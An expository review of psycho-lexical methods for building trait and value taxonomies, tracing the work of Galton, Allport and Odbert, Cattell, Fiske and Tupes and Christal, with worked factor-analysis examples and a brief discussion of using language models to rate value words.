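# Psycho-lexical methods for deriving value taxonomies, from Allport and Cattell to language models

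## How a taxonomy is derived from words

Psycho-lexical research uses the vocabulary of a language to classify how people differ. Researchers collect the words for these differences, ask people to rate themselves or others on each word, and look for the few dimensions along which the ratings vary together. Those dimensions, with the words that belong to each, form a taxonomy. Psychologists developed the method by studying personality traits, starting with Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert's 1936 list of English trait words. Its best-known product is the Big Five, a set of five broad trait factors. Since 2002 psychologists have also applied the method to values, where the resulting taxonomies compete with Shalom Schwartz's circle of ten basic values, which was derived from theory.

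A trait is a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way. A value is something a person considers important and uses to guide choices. Researchers use the same procedure to derive taxonomies of both, and it involves more human judgement than its reliance on dictionaries might suggest.

### The lexical hypothesis

The procedure rests on the lexical hypothesis, the assumption that a language comes to have words for the differences between people that matter to its speakers. Lewis Goldberg's article *The structure of phenotypic personality traits* (1993) gives a stronger version, that some or all of the world's languages develop single terms for the most important differences.

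The psychologist Raymond Cattell argued in 1943 that human behaviour has always been the most absorbing subject of conversation and the one for which people most need adequate words. He concluded that they will have found words for every aspect of it that was ever "of importance, interest, or utility" (reprinted in Saucier and Goldberg, 1996, *The Language of Personality*). Speakers keep using terms that are useful and stop using those that are not.

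Saucier and Goldberg divide the lexical hypothesis into two parts. The first is that attributes worth noticing get words. The second is that the more important an attribute is, the more heavily a language represents it. Heavy representation can mean that a great many languages have a term for the attribute, or that one language has a dense cluster of near-synonyms for it, as English has with honest, truthful, sincere, upright and straight. The statistics depend on these clusters, because people's ratings on near-synonyms will correlate, and the correlated words will form a dimension in the analysis.

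This does not imply that every word names a real cause. Saucier and Goldberg (2001) stress in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* that personality words refer to what an observer can see, so they supply a framework for description and not necessarily for explanation. For example, "phlegmatic" comes from a discarded theory that attributed calmness to an excess of phlegm, but the word still describes people well. In their 1996 chapter, they reject the inference that a matching thing exists because a word for it exists, which they call "naive realism". They think a single adjective proves very little in a language as rich as English, so they rely on large groups of related words.

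Saucier and Goldberg give more weight to familiar and common words than to rare ones, but they posit only some correspondence between how fully a language represents an attribute and how much it matters. The hypothesis doesn't equate frequency with importance, since words can be frequent for many other reasons. People say "money" far more often than "integrity" because they regularly have to pay for things, and counts of "fair" include its uses for weather, hair and festivals.

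Critics such as the psychologist Jack Block have objected that a dictionary records the distinctions of amateurs, and that a science of personality should use better ones. The 1996 chapter replies that scientific concepts often start as folk concepts. Height, weight and age are everyday concepts, and a science of physical differences needs them, along with others. The chapter's more practical argument is probably stronger, because it does not assume that ordinary speakers are wise. An investigator can write an unlimited number of questionnaire sentences, and can hardly avoid favouring those that suit a theory he or she already holds. A language has a finite number of single words for personality, so a researcher who starts from the whole list can at least show what went in and what came out.

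Each language therefore needs its own list. Anthropologists and psychologists call work emic if it starts from the categories of one culture, as when a study draws adjectives from a Korean dictionary and analyses Korean students' ratings of them. They call it etic if it applies the same categories to all cultures, as when a study translates an American questionnaire into Korean. If the translated questionnaire yields the same five dimensions in Seoul as in Oregon, this shows that Koreans can use those dimensions, but it does not show whether they would have arrived at them from their own vocabulary. In practice, most lexical studies combine the two approaches, finding the local dimensions first and then correlating them with imported ones.

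### Traits and values

Many words can name either a trait or a value. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi use creativity as their example in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*. A creative person does and thinks creative things, while a person who values creativity considers it important and would like to be creative, but may never create anything. Ambition, independence, honesty and order can also be either traits or values. "Ruth is orderly" means that Ruth keeps things tidy, whereas "order matters to Ruth" could be true even if her desk is always a mess.

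Values differ from traits in that they motivate people rather than describe them. Parks-Leduc and her co-authors pooled 60 studies that had measured both the Big Five and Schwartz's values in the same people. The correlations were consistent and made theoretical sense, but they were not generally large. *The Big Five personality factors and personal values*, an earlier study of 246 students, had found a similar pattern, in which openness to experience correlated with valuing self-direction, and agreeableness with valuing benevolence. A taxonomy of traits therefore cannot serve as a taxonomy of values, even where the two share half their vocabulary.

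Lexical researchers distinguish traits from values largely by the question they ask respondents. Those studying traits mostly present adjectives, such as "honest", and ask how well each describes a person. Those studying values mostly present nouns, such as "honesty", and ask how important each is as a guide in the respondent's life.

The difference between traits and values also affects the lexical hypothesis itself. The argument for trait words is that people can observe one another's behaviour and need to discuss what they see. A value may never show in conduct, so if important values also acquire words, it must be for other reasons. Presumably people praise, advise, quarrel and justify themselves, and have to name the values they appeal to. This is plausible, but it extends an argument that psychologists made for traits.

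### From the dictionary to a table of ratings

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the classical procedure in four steps: compile the terms, refine the list, collect ratings, and extract the dimensions statistically.

To compile a word list, researchers read a whole dictionary, or a sample of its pages, and extract every word that can describe a person. One German team extracted 5,101 adjectives such as "cynical", 2,212 nouns for types of person such as "cynic", and 3,607 nouns for attributes such as "cynicism". Most trait researchers then use only the adjectives, but Yurok, a language of northern California, has none, so its speakers describe people with other kinds of words.

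Refining the list removes most of the collected words. Saucier and Goldberg's 1996 chapter lists the usual candidates for exclusion: physical descriptions (tall), appearance (good-looking), pure evaluations (excellent), social roles (professional), effects on others (popular) and passing states (embarrassed). Researchers also remove metaphors such as "snaky" and words that hardly anyone knows, such as "gnathonic". These categories have no sharp boundaries, so panels of judges decide which words to exclude. In a Dutch project, four people first decided which adjectives named stable traits, and the team later kept those that fitted best into sentences such as "He is ____ by nature". In Rome, four experts and then 22 laypeople rated how useful each word was for describing personality.

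The figures below come from the review that Saucier and Goldberg published in 2001.

| Language | Words collected | Words rated | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 8,690 | 551 | 400 self-ratings, 200 ratings of acquaintances |
| Italian (Rome) | 8,532 | 492 | 274 participants |
| Hungarian | over 8,000 | 561 | 400 university students |
| Czech | 4,145 | 366 | 397 people |
| Polish | 1,839 | 290 | 369 high-school students |

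Researchers removed between 84 and 94 percent of the words before the main ratings began, and this selection can determine which factors emerge. In *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, Saucier (1997) had 15 judges sort 500 of the most familiar English words for people into dispositions, states, social evaluations and terms of physical appearance. With the disposition words he obtained a stable Big Five. A wider selection produced an attractiveness factor, which a study cannot find if it removes words like "good-looking" at the start. The claim that a lexical taxonomy covers everything important therefore applies only to the words that were kept.

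The ratings form a table with one row for each respondent and one column for each word. Respondents typically rate themselves or someone they know on a scale, such as 1 to 9, and the choice of person changes the result. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, had students use the same 57 pairs of opposites to rate themselves, someone they liked and someone they did not like. The agreeableness factor accounted for between 9 and 13 percent of the variance when each kind of target was analyzed separately, and 23 percent when liked and disliked people were analyzed together. The separate figures were lower because of restriction of range. If all the people in a sample are warm, ratings of warmth vary little and so correlate only weakly with other ratings. Value ratings are prone to the same problem, since few people call honesty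 or health unimportant.

Respondents also use rating scales differently, and some rate everything high. Many researchers therefore ipsatize the data, rescaling each person's ratings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that each score shows how high the person rated a word relative to the others. Parks-Leduc and colleagues advise a correction of this kind for values. However, some people may really value more things than others do, and rescaling removes that difference. It can also affect which structure a study finds. In one Turkish study, a Big Five structure appeared in the ipsatized ratings but not in the raw ones.

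### From ratings to dimensions

The analysis starts from correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the ratings of two words rise and fall together across respondents. At 1, respondents who rate one word higher always rate the other proportionally higher; at 0, there is no linear relation; and at −1, they always rate the other proportionally lower. Five hundred words yield 124,750 correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Factor analysis, in the broad sense, replaces the many variables with a few factors that summarise the relations among them (Goldberg and Velicer, 2006, *Principles of Exploratory Factor Analysis*).

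In an invented example, a sample of people rates the importance of kindness, helpfulness, success and wealth. Kindness and helpfulness correlate 0.6, as do success and wealth, and each word correlates 0.1 with both words in the other pair.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the four columns that has the largest variance, then the sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many sums, called components, as words. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. Since each standardised column has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues of four words add up to 4. Here they are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The first two components account for 3.2 of the 4 units of variance, or 80 percent, so a researcher would keep those two and drop the others.

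A loading is the correlation between a word's ratings and a component, as long as the components are uncorrelated with one another. The loadings in the example are as follows.

| Word | Component 1, before rotation | Component 2, before rotation | Component 1, after rotation | Component 2, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
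| Success | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Wealth | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Before rotation, the larger component is a general tendency to call things important, and the smaller one contrasts care for others with getting ahead. Rotation turns the two axes together, in this case by 45 degrees, without moving the words. Researchers most often use varimax, a rule for placing the axes so that, as far as possible, each component has a few high loadings and the rest near zero. After rotation, kindness and helpfulness load mainly on one component, and success and wealth on the other. Together the two components still account for 80 percent of the variance. The correlations fit the rotated and unrotated versions equally well, and researchers prefer the rotated one because its components are easier to name. The claim that people have a value of benevolence and a value of achievement therefore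 depends partly on where researchers placed the axes.

Factor analysis in the narrow sense assumes that a few unobserved causes produce the correlations. Unlike PCA, it also allows each word some variance of its own, from error or from whatever is peculiar to that word. If a factor model treats the two words in each pair alike, the rotated loadings in the example fall from 0.89 to 0.77, and 40 percent of each word's variance stays outside the factors. With many words and strong correlations, the two methods usually give similar groupings. But a component only summarizes the ratings at hand, while a factor is meant to represent an unobserved cause of them, and the model's good fit does not prove that such a cause exists.

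Researchers must also decide how many dimensions to keep. In the example, the choice is clear because the eigenvalues drop from 1.4 to 0.4. In real data they decline gradually, so researchers use rules of thumb, compare the eigenvalues with those from random numbers, or check whether the same dimensions appear in another sample.

To compare dimensions from two samples they use Tucker's congruence coefficient. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of word i on the two factors, then

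φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the loadings on one factor are a constant positive multiple of those on the other. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, report that proposed thresholds range from 0.80 to 0.95, with general agreement that factors with a coefficient below 0.80 do not match. Researchers commonly treat values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as equality.

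These demands are easier to meet than they look. In the four-word example, the unrotated general component and the rotated kindness component have a congruence of 0.75, though they would get quite different names. The coefficient tends to be high whenever most loadings are positive. Lovik and colleagues cite one set of positive loadings whose congruence with a reordered copy of itself is at least 0.67, whatever the order. The coefficient also requires loadings on the same words, so comparing languages means translating the words. The etic problem therefore returns when the results of emic studies are compared.

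Once researchers have a dimension, they commonly turn its words into a scale and report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items measure together. The standardised formula, which appears in *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, needs only the number of items k and their average correlation r̄:

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Alpha is 0.75 for kindness and helpfulness alone. For all four words it is 0.59, because the average correlation falls to 0.27. With six words like kindness and six like success, and the same correlations as before, alpha rises to 0.85. Many researchers would be satisfied with that figure, even though the scale mixes two nearly unrelated things. According to *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, internal consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a scale to measure one thing. Near-synonyms, which word lists tend to contain, inflate alpha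 further. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical rating scales, treats values above 0.90 as a sign that items may repeat each other.

### Grouping by meaning and grouping by covariation

In the four-word example, kindness and helpfulness have similar meanings, and people who prize one tend to prize the other. The analysis uses only this covariation, which need not match similarity in meaning. Here are invented ratings by six people, on a scale from 1 to 7.

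| Respondent | Piety | Spirituality | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A thesaurus would group piety with spirituality, but in these ratings the two have a correlation of exactly 0, while piety and cleanliness correlate at 0.93. A and B might have had a strict religious upbringing that stressed cleanliness, while D might meditate but care little for piety or cleanliness. A taxonomy derived from the ratings would group piety with cleanliness, which would accurately describe these six people's values but would not show what the words mean.

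Researchers have long disputed how far the two groupings diverge in real data. Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued in 1980 that people who rate an acquaintance rely more on their beliefs about which words belong together than on memories of what the acquaintance did. If they were right, covariation in the ratings would mostly reflect the meanings of the words. Peabody and Goldberg tested this by collecting judgments of word meaning as well as ratings of real people. Four judges, who rated nobody, estimated how similar in meaning each of the 114 adjectives in the 57 pairs was to each pair. Peabody and Goldberg then analyzed both kinds of data in the same way, using PCA with varimax.

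The two structures resembled each other. Congruence averaged about 0.75, whether the comparison was between two sets of ratings of people, two sets of meaning judgements, or one of each. It ranged from almost 0.90 for conscientiousness to about 0.60 for emotional stability. By the thresholds above, an average of 0.75 indicates only a loose resemblance, though ratings of people matched one another no better than they matched meaning judgements. The meaning judgements were also cruder. Two of the four judges saw connections nearly everywhere, and their data yielded essentially three broad factors.

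The value words "honest", "moral" and "fair" formed a small factor of their own in the judgements of meaning, but no such factor appeared consistently in the ratings of people. The students did not use these words as a separate dimension when describing themselves and their acquaintances, even though speakers evidently regard them as a group.

Computers have since made it much easier to group words by meaning. A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers on a huge body of text until those estimates are good. Instruction tuning is further training on requests and suitable answers, so that the model answers a question instead of just continuing it. Language models, like simpler programs before them, also produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent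 words or texts so that similar meanings lie close together. Clustering the embeddings of value words takes minutes and requires no respondents. It produces the kind of structure that Peabody and Goldberg's four judges produced, and would put piety next to spirituality.

Ye and colleagues obtain ratings by having language models score text that other models wrote. The resulting table has the same form as one from human respondents. But the scoring models have learned from text how words go together, and their scores might reproduce those associations. If so, Shweder and D'Andrade's suspicion about human raters would apply to the models at least as strongly.

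## 1884 to 1947: the trait dictionary and Cattell's reduction of it

### The first counts

In *Measurement of Character* (1884), Francis Galton, an English scientist who studied heredity, made one of the earliest estimates of how many English words describe character. He read sample pages from the index of Roget's Thesaurus and estimated that the whole index contained at least a thousand such words. He wanted to know how many aspects of character there might be to measure. He had come to believe that conduct depends mostly on durable causes after comparing sons with their fathers, collecting cases of twins who behaved alike even when apart, and spending months observing his own decisions. He noticed that each word had its own shade of meaning but shared much of its meaning with some of the others.

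Factor analysts would later use this overlap. Galton thought it impossible to define any aspect of character, so he proposed setting tests that would provoke a display of it and recording what people did. Goldberg suggests in *The structure of phenotypic personality traits* that Galton may have been among the first to recognise the lexical hypothesis. That is rather generous, since Galton took it for granted that the conspicuous aspects of character have names, and then put the names aside.

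The next attempts were in German. In 1926 the philosopher Ludwig Klages turned to everyday language as a source of personality attributes, and in 1933 the psychologist Franziska Baumgarten published the first extensive list of German words for personality. *Towards a Taxonomy of Personality Descriptors in German* (Angleitner, Ostendorf and John, 1990) reports that Baumgarten's list led to no further research in German but influenced Allport and Odbert, whose English list appeared in 1936.

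### Allport and Odbert's four columns

Allport and Odbert worked through an unabridged Webster's New International Dictionary and took every term that could "distinguish the behavior of one human being from that of another". They preferred adjectives and generally included a noun only if the dictionary had no matching adjective. The resulting list, which Allport called "a semantic nightmare", had 17,953 terms.

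Later accounts differ on which edition they used. The psychologist Warren Norman, who worked from the list in the 1960s, says they used the 1925 edition and gives a total of 17,954 terms, in a passage quoted in PIE Lab's *Documentation of Trait Descriptive Adjective and Type Nouns (TDATN)*. Goldberg says they used the second edition.

*Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes the four columns into which Allport and Odbert sorted the terms. The first held traits, such as sociable, aggressive and fearful, which Allport and Odbert understood as consistent and stable ways of adjusting to one's surroundings. The second held passing states, moods and activities, so "afraid" went there although "fearful" was in the first. The third held judgements of a person's conduct or reputation, such as excellent, worthy and irritating. The fourth held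 physical characteristics, talents, metaphors and other doubtful cases. Only the 4,504 terms in the first column, about 1 percent of the words in the dictionary, counted as names of real traits. The other three columns held the remaining 13,449. Allport and Odbert also reviewed earlier lists of English or German trait words, most of which contained between 3,000 and 5,000 words.

Each term could go into only one column, and Allport and Odbert showed that judges did not completely agree on which. In the 1980s, as John and his co-authors report, psychologists proposed defining each category by its clearest cases instead. In the German study, judges differed even on the simpler question of whether a word belonged on the list at all. Two trained judges independently read each part of a German dictionary. Of the 4,827 adjectives that at least one judge picked as relevant to personality, both picked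 only 2,658. Angleitner and colleagues kept every word that either judge had chosen. If they had required both to agree, their list of adjectives would have been 45 percent shorter.

Allport and Odbert also argued that each period describes people by its own standards and interests, so the vocabulary is not a neutral record of human nature. They traced "sincere", "pious" and "bigoted" to the Protestant Reformation and "selfish" to the Presbyterians, and they added that many traits never receive a name. Most of their historical examples are words of moral judgement, so their warning applies more strongly to a taxonomy of values than to one built on words like "talkative".

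### The column of judgements

Allport wanted to separate what a person is like from how other people judge it. A person called worthy presumably has some trait that earned the description, but the word does not identify it. One person may be an excellent colleague because she is patient and another because he is quick, so a psychologist who wants to predict their behaviour needs the words "patient" and "quick" rather than "excellent". Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, describes the resulting rule as keeping words for objectively real, stable tendencies and setting value judgements aside.

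The rule is hard to apply because so many words both describe and judge. To call a person honest is to describe how they behave and also to approve of it. Someone had to decide which part of each word's meaning mattered more. Most researchers took only the trait column, so that decision determined whether the word reached later studies.

Allport and Odbert's third column contained words such as "worthy", which express other people's verdict on someone rather than what that person holds important. It was therefore not a list of values, but speakers use such words to apply their values to one another. Lexical research mostly left these words out for half a century, which was probably a large loss. When Angleitner and colleagues sorted their German adjectives into 13 categories, evaluations were among the three most extensively represented kinds of description. By the lexical hypothesis, that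 should have been a reason to study them.

The preference for adjectives also caused the list to miss some values. "Peaceful" can describe how someone behaves, but peace as something a person wants for the world is not a way of behaving, so a search for words that distinguish people by their behaviour will miss it. Words such as "pious", "loyal" and "ambitious" do suggest what a person cares about, and they could enter the list as descriptions of conduct. But a study of those words shows how piously people behave rather than how much they value piety. *The lexical approach to personality* (John, Angleitner and Ostendorf, 1988) reviewed half a century of this research and suggested that values might form an additional dimension beyond the five that researchers usually found.

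### Cattell's trait sphere

Raymond Cattell wanted to reduce Allport and Odbert's list to a short set of measurable dimensions. In *The Description of Personality* (1943), he complained that earlier factor analysts had studied whichever traits happened to interest them, although factor analysis can find only the factors represented in the data it is given. He observed that all but two of the investigators who had found a factor of will and character were English, and that every study that had found a dominance factor was American.

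His remedy was to sample evenly from all the trait words in the language, whose full range he called the trait sphere. He thought this would cover every aspect of personality that affects other people, and accepted that it would cover little else. He wrote that if chairs, automobiles and cheeses could talk, we would have trait terms for light and heavy sitters and for the various ways of changing gear.

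Cattell also answered the objection that many traits have no name. Almost every trait word he examined had exact synonyms and many approximate ones, which suggested to him that English had reached saturation. This is not a strong argument, because speakers may have many words for the traits they already recognise and still have none for others. Cattell himself quoted a study that used the phrase "youthful intentness of speech or manner" because no single word would do.

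A set of n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise correlations, so the number grows roughly with the square of n. In the 1940s researchers had to work out each one by hand. The table shows how this affected Cattell.

| Stage | Variables | Correlations among them | How Cattell arrived at the variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait column | 4,504 | 10,140,756 | Taken over from Allport and Odbert |
| Trait sphere | 171 | 14,535 | Sorting by meaning, with additions from psychology |
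| Clusters | 60 | 1,770 | Correlations above a cutoff |
| Final variables | 35 | 595 | Correlations, reviews of the literature and judgements of importance |

### From 4,504 words to 171 variables

A psychologist and a student of literature independently sorted the trait words into groups of synonyms. They were to group words only if an average educated person would treat them as roughly interchangeable in describing someone. Cattell wanted them to judge only meaning, because grouping traits they thought occurred in the same people would assume in advance what the correlations were supposed to show.

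After two or three months the two lists had become very similar, and each had about 200 categories. Where the sorters disagreed, the categories often blended into one another with no natural gap, and Cattell says they had to divide them by "arbitrary incisions". The sorters then met with other psychologists and discussed the difficult cases until everyone accepted a single list of about 160 categories. Cattell gives no figure for how often the two sorters had agreed before the discussion.

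The sorters dropped several hundred words as too vague ("haltless"), too figurative ("macaronic", "puffy") or too rare, although Cattell had introduced this stage as one that rejected no terms. They also added a few hundred others, mostly from the column of temporary states, because words like "grateful" and "rebellious" can also describe lasting attitudes. They left out most words with prefixes such as "un-" and "over-" if they already had the stem. The finished categories held an average of 13.4 approximate synonyms, or about 2,100 words in total, fewer than half the number in the original column.

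The categories differed greatly in size, with 48 synonyms around "talkative", 24 around "frank" and six around "clever". Cattell considered these differences irrelevant, pointing out that English speakers keep coining slang for being drunk or short of money, for reasons that have little to do with how useful the words are. But by giving every category one variable, he discarded the density of words around an attribute, which Saucier and Goldberg later treated as the central evidence. In a study that uses single words, 48 synonyms for "talkative" could produce a large factor on their own, whereas Cattell's study gave talkativeness the same weight as claustrophobia.

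To save space, the sorters also combined opposites, so that most variables became pairs such as honest and dishonest. Cattell knew this was risky. The opposite of "creative" might be "sterile" or "destructive", and he argued that the true opposite of "acquisitive" is merely "nonacquisitive", since a person can be both acquisitive and generous. When in doubt he kept the terms separate, but he judged the doubtful cases by his own theory of the kinds of trait. The final list still pairs pious with worldly, reverent with rebellious and selfish with self-denying. A rater who has to choose between "reverent" and "rebellious" cannot describe someone as both. This matters for research on values, because one of the main questions is which values conflict, and researchers cannot find that out from ratings on such pairs.

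Cattell then added material from a century of psychology, including the classical temperaments, the inferiority complex, and introversion and extraversion. He broke each type down into its component traits and was astonished that nearly all of them fitted into categories already drawn from the dictionary. He took this as support for relying on the dictionary. The support would be stronger if the people who judged the fit had not also drawn up the categories.

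The exceptions were abilities and interests, for which he thought psychology had more precise categories than the dictionary. Among the interests, he included all six types that the philosopher Eduard Spranger had proposed: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. The Allport-Vernon Study of Values, a 1931 questionnaire, is also based on these types. Thus, although the list of 171 variables was supposedly lexical, those closest to values came largely from Spranger's theory.

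### Ratings and clusters

Cattell next obtained ratings of 100 adults over 25. He tried to represent the general population, and included domestic servants, janitors, a lumberjack and a Nova Scotian fisherman. One close acquaintance of each person rated that person as above or below average on each of the 171 variables.

Cattell chose this crude scale partly because it made the arithmetic manageable. He could use printed diagrams to read off tetrachoric correlations from the above-or-below judgements. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly two traits would correlate if raters had placed people on a continuous scale, assuming that both traits follow a bell curve. Suppose half of the 100 people are above average on each trait. If 50 people are either above average on both traits or below average on both, the estimate is 0. If 65 are, it is about 0.45, and if 82 are, it is about 0.84.

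Cattell laid out the 14,535 correlations on a table 14 feet square and looked for clusters, sets of traits that all correlated with one another. There were too many correlations to use more sensitive methods, so he inspected the table and chose two cutoffs, 0.45 and 0.84, to pick out roughly the top tenth and the top hundredth of the values. Within a cluster, every trait had to correlate at least 0.45 with every other.

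The search was mechanical, and Cattell did not look at what the clusters contained until he had to name them. But he admitted that well-separated clusters do not exist in nature. He found a straggling network, and the cutoff determined whether two overlapping groups counted as one cluster or two. When the true tetrachoric correlation between two traits is 0.45, an estimate from 100 people has a typical error of about 0.15, so it could easily have come out at 0.3 or 0.6. A second sample of 100 would presumably have given somewhat different clusters.

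Cattell listed 60 clusters, which covered only about four fifths of the 171 variables. He considered four of the remaining traits practically important, so he added the small clusters they belonged to. The cluster he called "Sociable, warm" included Spranger's social interest alongside hearty, responsive and two kinds of sociability, so an interest became part of a trait because the same people scored high on both.

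Cattell titled another cluster "Christian". Its traits were grateful, kind on principle, self-denying, unresentful and masochistic. The correlations showed only that acquaintances tended to give these descriptions to the same people. The religious interpretation was his, and he called his titles provisional and "necessarily unsatisfactory". Each person also had just one rater, and a shared belief that grateful people are forgiving could have produced some of the correlations. Shweder and D'Andrade later suspected this of such ratings in general.

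### Thirty-five variables and twelve factors

Cattell thought the clusters described only the surface. He wanted to find their underlying causes, which he called source traits and identified with factors. Factor analysis took far more work than a table of correlations, so he needed a set of 30 to 40 variables that one researcher could handle.

Cattell gave three rules for choosing the variables. He treated traits that correlated above 0.8 as identical, because the ratings themselves had a reliability of only 0.7 to 0.8. Each separate cluster of four or more traits became a single variable. Traits that correlated with nothing else could stay if they had "a reasonable degree of practical importance", which he judged without any calculation.

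Cattell ended up with 35 variables, less than 1 percent of the terms he had started from. According to John and colleagues, he also drew on his own reviews of the psychological literature, and he cut the list so drastically mainly because of the cost of computation. Many of the 35 variables were bundles of behaviour rather than words, and the factor analysis could not separate traits within a bundle, even if they belonged to different factors.

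Cattell then ran several factor analyses with oblique rotation, which, unlike varimax, allows the factors to correlate because the axes need not be at right angles. He thought this more realistic, but it gives the researcher more freedom, and in 1943 he had listed the lack of an agreed method of rotation among the defects of factor analysis. He concluded that there were 12 factors, about one for every three variables, which leaves few variables to define each factor.

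Cattell (1947), in *Confirmation and clarification of primary personality factors*, tested the result on new people. He analysed ratings of and by 373 students, with a separate analysis of the 133 men among them. He found 11 factors, which he rotated "blind", without knowing which variables he was looking at, and judged nine or ten of them identical with factors from the earlier study. This is better evidence than a single analysis, but he had chosen the new study's variables to clarify the factors he already had, so a dimension his original selection had missed had little chance of appearing.

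### Reanalyses of Cattell's data

Cattell used his factors in the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire (16PF), which psychologists used for decades. Other researchers had trouble finding the factors in his own data. In 1961 the American researchers Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed correlations from eight samples, including one of Cattell's samples of college students. They found five strong factors that recurred "and nothing more of any consequence". In 1981 John Digman and Naomi Takemoto-Chock found clerical errors in Cattell's original work and concluded that his original model "cannot have been correct".

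Even careful researchers would have found it hard to avoid mistakes when calculating and copying hundreds of coefficients by hand, and few people could repeat the work to find them until computers became available. But the criticism is more serious than a dispute about how many factors to keep, because it concerns the numbers from which Cattell extracted the factors.

Cattell continued to defend a larger number of factors. He claimed that his factors appeared in self-reports, ratings by others and objective tests, although critics disputed this from 1960 onwards. He also held that personality has two levels. His factors correlate with one another, so analysing those correlations yields a few broader, second-order factors. On this view, researchers who found five dimensions had described the upper level.

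This argument has some merit. John and colleagues report that the second-order factors of the 16PF correspond to some extent to the Big Five. Cattell had also remarked in 1943 that 20 narrow clusters might reduce to only two or three factors, so the difference between a dozen and five need not mean that one side is wrong. A later study of 184 items from the 16PF, with 780 adults, produced 20 factors, and the items grouped much as the questionnaire's scoring keys said they should. But those items were written to measure the questionnaire's factors, so their grouping shows that they work together as intended and is little evidence of how many dimensions there are in the English vocabulary. Second-order factors also cannot correct errors in the correlations that supported the first-order factors.

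Cattell's list of variables fared better than his factors. It was short enough for other researchers to use, and several of the studies that established the Big Five started from his 35 variables or a selection of them. Agreement among these studies was evidence that the five factors did not depend on a particular sample of people. It was much weaker evidence that they did not depend on the choice of words, because the studies all relied on choices that Allport and Odbert, Cattell, and his two sorters had made before anyone collected ratings.

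## 1949 to the present: five trait factors and their test in other languages

### Five factors from Cattell's variables

In 1949 the American psychologist Donald Fiske obtained roughly the five factors that most personality researchers now use. He analysed ratings of 128 men who were about to begin graduate training in clinical psychology. The men had lived together for a week in an assessment programme, where they took tests in groups of four. At the end of the week each man rated himself and his three teammates on 22 scales. Three experienced clinicians, who had also seen his test results and interview reports, rated him too. Fiske took the scales from Cattell's 35 and simplified them. As Johnson points out, one of Cattell's scales ran from "sophisticated, intelligent, assertive" to "simple, stupid, submissive", and Fiske reduced it to assertive and submissive.

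All three kinds of rating gave much the same five factors, whereas Cattell had found 11 or 12. Tupes and Christal (1961), in *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings*, tried to explain the difference. According to Johnson, they suspected that Cattell's oblique rotation had caused it. They therefore applied orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, to eight correlation tables from very different settings.

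| People rated | Number | Raters | Scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force officer candidates | 790 | Everyone in the same training unit | 30 |
| A later class of candidates | 125 | Fellow candidates after three days, and a different set near the end of the six-month course | 30 |
| Officers at a staff school | 500 | A third of their seminar group | 30 |
| Cattell's male students | 133 | Men in the same residence | 35 |
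| Cattell's female students | 140 | Other women students | 35 |
| Fiske's graduate students | 128 | Teammates and, separately, clinicians | 22 |

Two of the six groups supplied two tables each. In the Air Force samples, each rater had to choose the one-third of the group that best fitted each end of a scale, so a generous rater could not rate everyone as cooperative.

Five factors emerged in seven of the eight analyses. In the other, the women's sample, the fifth factor split in two. Only 140 of the roughly 1,800 people were women, so the study provides little evidence about whether men and women share a structure. The next table lists the descriptions that, according to Johnson, helped define each factor in all eight analyses.

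| Tupes and Christal's label | Later name | Defining descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Surgency | Extraversion | Talkative, frank, adventurous, assertive, energetic |
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness | Good-natured, cooperative, trustful, adaptable, attentive to people |
| Dependability | Conscientiousness | Responsible, conscientious |
| Emotional Stability | Emotional Stability | Placid, poised, emotionally stable |
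| Culture | Intellect or Openness | Intellectual and cultured, polished, independent-minded |

Tupes and Christal did most of the rotation by hand, and they admitted that this lets a researcher force a preconceived pattern onto the data. They rotated the largest officer sample first, with no fixed idea of the result. For the later samples, they started from groups of scales that matched those first five factors and tended to make arbitrary choices the same way as before, so the later results were not independent of the first.

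As a check, they sent the staff-school correlations to a statistics section without identifying the scales. The statisticians extracted the factors again and rotated six by computer, using varimax. Five matched the hand-rotated factors, with no loading differing by more than 0.2, and the sixth had no loading above 0.24. This is convincing evidence against the charge of bias, though only for one sample.

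Tupes and Christal also raised the more serious doubt that Cattell's 35 scales might cover only five concepts, in which case the same five factors would appear in any group that used the scales. Tupes and Christal thought Allport and Odbert's words probably contained other fundamental factors. Some of the scales shared little variance with the rest, and might have formed their own factors if the studies had included more scales like them.

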